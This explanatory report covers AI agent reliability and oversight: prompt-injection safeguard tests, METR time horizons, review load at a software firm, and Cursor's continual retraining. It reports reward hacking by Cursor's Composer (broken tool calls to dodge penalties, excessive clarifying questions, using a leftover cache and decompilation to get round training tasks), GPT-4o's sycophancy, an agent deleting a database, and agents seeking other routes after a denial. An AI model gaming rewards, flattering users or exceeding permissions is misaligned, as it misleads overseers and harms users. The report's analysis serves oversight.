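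But the same tests support the defenders' advice. Without the safeguards, 29.7 per cent of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, one of the most resistant models in the earlier comparison, and with them none did. Much of the protection therefore came from two checks around the model, one that flags hostile incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions. These checks are detectors, so a new kind of attack may get past both. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2 per cent of scenarios. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

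But restrictions make an assistant less useful. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly let customers keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. That setting makes the assistant safer, but the assistant then can't compare a supplier's emailed offer with last year's contract, which is the sort of job companies buy it for. Some tasks may allow no acceptable compromise between safety and usefulness, and David C advises organisations that can't tolerate the remaining risk to consider not using a language model.

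## How reliability falls as tasks get longer (METR's measurements)

An agent can get a job wrong even when its permissions are sensible and its inbox contains no hostile email. It may misread a record or lose track of what it has already done, and a longer job gives it more chances to make such mistakes. The best-known measurements of this effect come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do without help.

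### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR now calculates it in four steps, described both in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

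1. METR writes self-contained tasks that software can score automatically. The current suite has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Professionals with about five years' experience attempt the tasks against the clock. METR averages the times of the successful attempts, using a geometric mean. For 29 per cent of tasks it has no usable timings and relies on an expert's value.
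3. The agent attempts each task about six times without human help. Staff also look for runs that earned their score by cheating.
4. METR fits a falling curve to the agent's results and reads off the task length at which predicted success is 50 or 80 per cent.

The curve is p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80 per cent horizon of h × 4^(−1/β), so the two horizons are further apart when the curve is flatter.

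A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee, unfamiliar with the project, could finish in two hours.

### The arithmetic of accumulated error

In the simplest model of a long task, every step has the same chance of success, the steps are independent, and one error ruins the result. The chance of finishing is then the chance of success at one step raised to the power of the number of steps. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of success, a 100-step task has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance. Raising that to 95 per cent requires a success rate of 0.95^(1/100), or about 99.95 per cent, at each step. Reliability engineers multiply probabilities in the same way for a machine that stops when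 any one part fails.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.95% | 99.5% | 95% | 78% |

The first column may help explain why most of the deployed agents in *Measuring Agents in Production* take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. An agent that completes each step correctly 99 per cent of the time still finishes ten steps nine times out of ten.

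The multiplication applies only to steps that depend on one another. If the shop's refund agent handles 100 separate complaints and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, the shop should expect about one wrong refund and 99 correct ones. METR likewise counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split the problems between them.

### Testing the simple model on two Claude models

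The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long it takes a human. The agent's success rate would then halve each time the task got longer by a fixed amount, as the amount of a radioactive substance halves over a fixed period.

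This assumption fixes the ratio between the two horizons. If an agent fails at a constant rate of λ per minute, its chance of getting through t minutes is e^(−λt). That chance falls to 80 per cent at t = ln 1.25 / λ, or 0.223/λ, and to 50 per cent at t = ln 2 / λ, or 0.693/λ. The first time is 0.32 of the second whatever the value of λ, so the 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon for every agent.

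METR's figures for two Anthropic models do not fit.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview, current suite | at least 16 h | at least 5.2 h | 3 h 6 min |

METR tested the two models on different sets of tasks, so the smaller gap for Mythos Preview is weak evidence that newer models are more consistent. Both models still fall well short of the prediction. If a company divided Opus 4.5's headline figure by three to estimate the length of tasks the model completes 80 per cent of the time, its estimate would be more than three times too long.

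A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Suppose 40 per cent of tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other 60 per cent are easy, with a half-life of 18 hours. Each kind follows Ord's model exactly. Together they give a 50 per cent horizon of about 4 hours 46 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of about 28 minutes, almost the figures for Opus 4.5. The hard tasks pull the average success rate below 80 per cent within half an hour, while the easy ones keep it above 50 per cent for hours. This mixture is invented, and many others would fit too.

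Repeated runs support the idea. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If runs were independent and task length alone set the chance of success, all of an agent's attempts at a task should have the same result about 60 per cent of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that they did 83 per cent of the time.

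When an agent fails a task, running it again helps less than the success rate suggests, because the task is probably one the agent can't do. The average may also not apply to a company with one recurring task. An agent that succeeds on 50 per cent of tasks of a given length might complete that particular task nearly every time or almost never.

### Can agents repair their own mistakes?

An agent can correct some of its errors because it reads the result of each action before choosing the next, whereas the multiplication treats every error as final. If a program crashes, for example, the agent sees the error message and can fix the code. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better logical reasoning and tool use. If an agent makes an error in 1 per cent of steps, repairing nine out of ten errors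 raises its chance of finishing 100 steps from 37 to about 90 per cent.

An early mistake can also affect later steps, as when later work relies on the false duplicate charge in the shop's records. An agent can repair a mistake most easily when it can see the mistake and undo it, as with code that fails a test. If it pays a refund to the wrong customer, it may see no sign of the error and have no way to reverse the payment.

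Researchers disagree about which effect is stronger. In February 2026 Ord withdrew his hypothesis and concluded that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on, which would happen if agents that get through the early steps tend to have found a workable approach. Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves can't establish this. Zhao proves that a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce exactly such a curve whenever the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon or less, as it is for both Claude models above. A failure rate that rises during each task could also produce the same curve.

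Zhao therefore compares repeated runs of the same task, which carry information that the curve lacks, and finds no evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results point against a falling rate. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. When Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed completing, the evidence against a falling rate disappears for all ten of the strongest models. The method also needs several assumptions that the data can't verify. Zhao suggests settling the question by having agents do the same task at several lengths, which METR's suite does not allow.

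### How fast horizons have grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for METR's plot before its November 2026 update. Nguyen and Fithian estimate the horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 4 minutes. The horizon of Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, is at least 240 times as long.

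METR published that last measurement with a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When an agent succeeds on most of the longest tasks in a suite, there are few failures from which to estimate its limit. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects the trend forward, leaves such models out for this reason. Small choices in the analysis also matter more near the limit of what the tasks can measure. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent.

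The trend is more certain than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. Equal jumps on the plot also may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

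METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but the models were weaker at judgment than at coding. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

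That difference matters to companies because much office work has no automatic scorer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing far shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. He used little or no data from Anthropic, and he criticizes the extrapolations more than METR's measurements. But METR's own findings also suggest that agents perform worse in real work. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic score.

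### Testing whole tasks

A typical test of a generative AI system asks it many separate questions and reports the share it answers correctly. This suits a chatbot, since a person reads each answer separately, but it is a poor guide to an agent. Two models that score 99 and 99.9 per cent look nearly identical in such a test. On a 100-step task where every step must succeed and errors are independent, however, the first would finish 37 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons to a general audience, observed that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the single steps.

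An organisation could keep its old test and raise the pass mark, but it would need about 6,000 correct answers in a row to be 95 per cent confident that an agent gets at least 99.95 per cent of steps right. Even then, the result would predict success on the whole task only if the steps were independent.

Testing the whole task is simpler. If an agent completes 59 cases in a row, the organisation can be 95 per cent confident that the agent's true success rate is at least 95 per cent, since a less reliable agent would do this less than 5 per cent of the time. The calculation does not depend on how errors accumulate or whether the agent repairs them. Software teams have long used tests of this kind, called end-to-end tests, before releasing a product.

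A published time horizon can't replace such a test. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A shop that wants no more than one wrong refund in 100 therefore has no METR figure to consult, and software tasks may not resemble billing complaints anyway.

The shop would have to write its own test and decide what counts as success. For a complaint, the shop would need to check that the right customer received the right amount once, that the records are accurate, and that the agent changed nothing else. A test based only on the agent's final message would miss a wrong payment, and Replit's agent showed how unreliable an agent's account of its own actions can be. Staff would therefore have to spend time inspecting the payment system after each run.

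The 59 cases should also be different complaints, chosen at random from those the shop receives. Repeated attempts at one task usually end the same way, so running a single complaint 59 times would mostly show whether the agent can handle that complaint.

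## Human review when agents double the work (a software firm, 2026)

An agent that passes its tests still needs people to check its daily work, and agents can produce work faster than people can read it. Software companies met this problem early because most already had a routine for checking work. A developer submits each code change as a pull request, a colleague reviews it, and the change then merges into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this routine at a company that told its developers to double their output.

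### A target of twice the output

The company sells software to other businesses and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave them twelve months to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer by using AI. They could use coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code without a spending limit.

He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

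AI may not have caused all of that increase, because the whole company was changing at the same time. To estimate AI's effect, the researchers used staggered difference-in-differences, which compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI and used colleagues' output in the same months to estimate how it would have changed without AI. By their main estimate, AI use had raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. But developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods also gave smaller effects for starting to use AI, one of which was not statistically significant.

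He and colleagues consider their results an upper bound, not an industry average. The company was young and keen on AI, paid for unlimited use, and had a lot of new code. Adopting AI raised output by about 44 per cent in newer parts of the code but only about 12 per cent in older parts, where the effect could have been due to chance.

### What happened to the reviewers

The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

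The company closed most of the gap with automated reviewers. The figures in the last column below are approximate because they combine the study's percentages with the 3.1-fold growth in volume.

| Type of review | Share before | Share at the end | Number of pull requests, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% | 14 times |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 2.4 times |
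| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 1.7 times |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 9 times |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, so the number of commented reviews grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Approvals without a comment doubled per reviewer, and about nine times as many changes as before went through without any human review.

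Pull requests that received a review with comments also took longer to merge. Before the surge, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall speed recovered because fewer changes went through this kind of review.

### Did the quality of the code hold?

Despite this, the share of pull requests that merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues call "essentially flat". The share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if weaker review had let through many more faulty changes.

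The researchers also checked whether developers soon had to repair AI-authored code. In the week after merging an AI-authored change, the developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after merging other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. The extra fixes therefore probably came from developers being busier rather than from worse code.

Quality may well have held. Even before the target, people approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, so human review may have caught fewer faults than one would expect from its 89 per cent coverage. The automated reviewers may also have caught faults that people used to find.

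He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality. The merge rate is weak evidence because a more lenient review lets more changes merge. Reversals don't reveal defects that nobody has noticed, or code that will be hard to maintain. Even if the percentage of faulty changes holds steady, a larger total means more of them to deal with, and the study estimates that AI use raised the number of reversals per developer by a factor of 1.4. Better evidence would come from tracing each service failure to the change that caused it and recording whether a person had reviewed that change.

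The result may not carry over to other work, because code is held for approval, software can test it, and developers can often reverse it. A refund issued by an AI agent may have none of these protections.

### How much checking people can do

Suppose a company runs 20 agents that each take 200 actions a day, and a person needs 30 seconds to check each action. Checking all 4,000 takes 33 hours a day, the full working time of nearly five people. If 5 per cent of the actions could have serious consequences, checking only those 200 takes 1.7 hours.

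The saving depends on each check taking only 30 seconds. In that time, a reviewer may be able to see that a refund matches the price of an order, but probably can't find out whether the customer paid twice. At five minutes each, checking the 200 serious actions would take almost 17 hours, which is more than two people's work. A company should time some thorough checks before it decides how many agents its staff can supervise.

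### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Even with enough reviewers, a firm can still miss errors, because people tend to trust automated systems too readily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of this tendency, called automation bias, from aviation and medical diagnosis. It also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

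Approval fatigue sets in when people have to answer so many requests for permission that they stop reading them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users are also trying to get their own work done while they supervise the agent. Sending fewer requests may reduce this fatigue, but it won't help a reviewer who reads a plausible but wrong result and believes it.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice plausible errors by asking 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not detect. The instructions had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

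Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. Visible activity is therefore a poor measure of care, and some of the approvals without comments at He and colleagues' company may have followed a close reading.

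Seeing the agent fail seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that one warning won't keep a reviewer alert for a whole week.

Approval fatigue also appears in accident reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

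Attackers could exploit this weakness. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

Some research suggests that automation bias is weaker among people who know the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing realistic tasks, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of cases, compared with 9.0 per cent for the general public. A company can therefore improve its chances of catching agents' mistakes by choosing reviewers who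 could do the task themselves.

### What experienced users do

Some experienced users stop approving individual actions, but they may still be supervising the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks users to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned these requests off completely in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for people with around 750 sessions.

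Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. It argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, because such rules would slow the work without necessarily making it safer.

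This interpretation is reasonable, because a person who no longer answers hundreds of routine requests has more attention left for important moments. The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, and does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

But people can interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who approve each action also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad action when the agent asks. The rise from 5 to 9 per cent could therefore have come from users changing how they stop the agent, even if they caught no more errors.

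Anthropic thinks the growth in automatic approval suggests growing trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or deadline pressure. Dissanayake and colleagues found that skill in the programming language predicted who fixed the hidden defects, but experience with agents did not. Beginners fixed 17 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although the groups had only six and seven people.

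Anthropic's data have other limits, most of which the company acknowledges. They cover only Anthropic's models, mainly in software work, which is unusually easy to test. Claude classified the sessions, and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data. Anthropic also sells the product, so it has a commercial interest in rules that allow agents more freedom.

A separate sample covered nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. People appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible. In the example of 4,000 actions a day, that would be 32, which one person could check in under three hours at five minutes each. The share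 could be much higher for an agent that mostly sends emails or payments.

### Three ways to supervise an agent

A person who approves every action can stop any of them before it takes effect. But this takes time, and the reviewer can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the action under review may not contain the information the reviewer needs. As with the shop's refund agent, a routine search and a routine reply can together leak a customer's data. Denying a request may not be enough either, because agents then look for another way to proceed.

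A company can save time by asking for approval only when an action could do serious harm. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. The software blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. But it can sort actions wrongly. If it recognises 95 per cent of the 200 serious actions a day in the example, the other ten go ahead without anyone seeing them.

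Fewer approval requests don't guarantee better decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve or block every action. A second group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and mostly chose to have the agent ask each time. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the share of excessive actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in the group with rules.

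Yan's figures imply that about 60 per cent of the excessive actions went through in the group with rules, and about 40 per cent in the group that approved everything. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went through under the rules. The experiment compared whole designs, so it can't show why the rules did worse. It also involved only 18 actions, so it is weak evidence of how people would cope with hundreds of requests a day.

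The last option is to let the agent work while a person watches and can stop it. This works only if the person notices a problem in time. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds, too fast for most people to react. People also stop watching. One of the users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed admitted to scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

Agreeing on a plan beforehand may help more than watching closely. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four forms of supervision with 48 people. Agents made fewer problematic moves under the plan-based forms, but people were not correspondingly better at intervening once a problem was visible. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. They also set limits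 and planned with the agent before it started, and they monitored its work and reviewed the result.

A company can combine these methods by using permissions to block actions the agent never needs, having a person approve irreversible actions, and checking a random sample of the rest afterwards, as auditors do with invoices. If 1 per cent of routine actions are wrong, a random sample of 299 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. Checking the sample takes about two and a half hours at 30 seconds per action. A sample of this size will usually miss an error that occurs once in 10,000 actions, so the company still needs to be able to undo the actions it doesn't check.

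## A coding agent retrained on its users every few hours (Cursor, 2026)

Testing an agent and reviewing its work are both less useful if the agent changes before anyone reads the results. Cursor, whose coding tool PocketOS was using when it lost its database, also trains its own coding model, Composer. In March 2026 the company said it retrains Composer on its users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Such retraining is uncommon, but Cursor's account shows that a vendor can replace a system several times a day after it has been approved.

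### From a user's reaction to a new model

Developers usually train coding models in simulated software projects. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person giving the instructions. Cursor therefore also trains on real sessions with users.

In reinforcement learning (RL), software gives a model's outputs a score, called a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

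1. Cursor serves users a checkpoint, one saved version of Composer's weights. They reach it through Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model.
2. Software in the code editor records how users respond to Composer's work.
3. Cursor's systems turn these records, which come from billions of tokens of use, into rewards.
4. Training adjusts all the weights in the direction the rewards favour.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant declines.
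6. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one and the cycle starts again.

The speed helps the training, because in a five-hour cycle all or nearly all the data come from the version that Cursor is about to adjust. Data from older versions would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor measured the gains with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are user reactions, much like those the training rewards, so they can't show whether the code improved in ways users don't notice. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues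 often accepted code with hidden defects, and a loop like Cursor's could count such code as a success.

### Two faults in the reward

Reward hacking means earning a high training score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. For example, a model might learn to split code into needlessly small functions because doing so improves its score on a complexity measure. Cursor found two cases of reward hacking in Composer.

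One involved tool calls, the requests by which Composer reads files or runs commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Suppose a completed task scores +1 and a failed one −1. On a task that Composer completes 30 per cent of the time, a genuine attempt scores −0.4 on average, while a broken call avoids this penalty because the example is discarded. Composer started to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and scoring them as bad. If a broken call also scored −1, it would be worse than the −0.4 average for a genuine attempt. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how Cursor noticed the problem.

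In the other case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Staff caught this through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate of editing was stable.

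An outside reviewer would find the clarifying questions harder to catch, because each one looks like good behaviour. A safety test that counted harmful edits would have shown an improvement. The fault was visible only in the rate of editing across many sessions, which Cursor can measure but a single customer may not be able to.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to sustain with real users. In a simulation, a hack produces a higher score, whereas people who need working code will complain, and each complaint helps Cursor repair the reward. This is plausible for faults that users can see, such as an assistant that stops editing.

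It's less convincing for steps in the middle of a long task. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, about a later model, explains that one failed tool call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward. Its example is a harmless request for a tool that doesn't exist. But if an agent opens a file it shouldn't read and the user likes the finished code, training can reward the whole run, including that step. Cursor now corrects some errors by inserting a short hint where they occur and training the model on it, but this helps only with errors Cursor has identified.

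The later model also found ways around training tasks that involved no real users. Cursor had removed features from existing programs and rewarded the model for rebuilding them. In one case, the model recovered details of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct the interface it needed. As with the access token at PocketOS, the agent had used something that people had left accessible. Cursor found both cases with AI monitoring tools.

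### What a quarterly review would examine

At one release every five hours, Cursor would produce about 34 versions a week and 437 in a 13-week quarter. These are maximums, because Cursor gives only its fastest pace, not the number of versions it has released. At that pace, a company that reviewed its AI tools every quarter, much as banks periodically revalidate their models, would examine a system that Cursor had already replaced many times. Even a one-day test, such as the run of 59 cases described earlier, could span five versions.

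Customers would also struggle to detect a change using their own records. Suppose the share of requests that end in an edit falls from 80 to 70 per cent. A company would need about 290 requests from before the drop and 290 from after to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If its staff make 20 requests a day, collecting the second set takes about two weeks, during which Cursor could release about 70 versions.

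Small declines can also add up. If a vendor accepts any version that tests at most 0.1 per cent worse than the last, 437 releases could each pass and together leave the model about 35 per cent worse than at the start (0.999⁴³⁷ ≈ 0.65). The vendor can catch this by comparing every version with a fixed one that someone has examined thoroughly. Jackson and colleagues describe the risk that an update is "worse than the previous one", which suggests that Cursor compares each version with the one before it, though it may make other comparisons too.

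An advantage of frequent releases is that a vendor that can retrain in five hours can also repair a fault in that time. A customer that insisted on reviewing each version for a month would keep the faulty one for longer. The customer could instead ask the vendor to record which version took each action, and to offer a version that stays fixed for a stated period. Cursor is also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, and those customers would then learn less about their own version from a published test of the standard model.

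The limits on an agent's account, by contrast, stay the same through all 437 versions.

### The same problem in a chatbot

Training on user feedback had already made a chatbot sycophantic, or too eager to please. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

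The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, to the training rewards. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had earlier written in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

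OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Results on its standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

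So an approved system could change for the worse before agents were involved. By then OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, all under the same name, so an organisation that had approved "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT had approved a series of models. The case also weakens Cursor's argument about real users, because users' ratings had helped to cause the problem and their approval in the A/B test helped to get the update released.

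Tool use makes such a change more serious, because retraining an agent can alter which commands it runs without asking for approval. Tool use also creates more ways to exploit the reward, such as escaping a penalty by producing a broken tool call. Jackson and colleagues warn that every step from collecting the data to calculating the reward is a possible weak point.

The faster pace leaves people less time to notice a problem. At OpenAI, the best warning before release was the unease of expert testers, who spend significant time with each new model. Jackson and colleagues do not mention any such hands-on testing in Cursor's five-hour cycle. OpenAI took two days to recognise the fault. In that time, a loop at Cursor's fastest pace could have produced nine more versions, each trained on reactions to the one before. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to block releases over behavioural problems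 even when the A/B results look good. That promise would be hard to keep if a company's experts had only a few hours with each version.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

Regulators had already planned for software that learns after it goes on sale. The EU AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both let developers describe future changes in advance, so that they don't need a new approval for each one. A coding assistant would normally fall outside both sets of rules, but an organisation could copy the approach.

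The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains when a later change requires another assessment. Under Article 3(23), a change is a "substantial modification" if the initial assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then counts as new and must be assessed again.

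Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation (European Commission, *Article 43*). A provider of hiring software could therefore retrain it regularly on recent applications. But the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, as CERRE notes, and retraining might shift the software's accuracy for different groups of applicants.

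Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Cursor's method is a feedback loop by design, since each version affects the user reactions that train the next.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. It left the three provisions on learning systems unchanged. Most high-risk systems already on sale by the relevant date will come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, so providers will need to know whether continual retraining counts as such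 a change. In June 2026, CERRE was still calling for official guidance on substantial modifications, in a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

**FDA change control plans.** For AI in medical devices, the FDA reviews a "predetermined change control plan" along with the application to sell the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each. Jha's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* explains that changes outside the plan still need FDA review.

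The table shows the FDA's format applied to a hypothetical program that looks for wrist fractures in X-rays, followed by an attempt to apply it to a general coding agent.

| Part of the plan | Fracture software | General coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intended changes | Retraining on new wrist X-rays from the same types of scanner | Any change in how it plans, edits code or uses tools |
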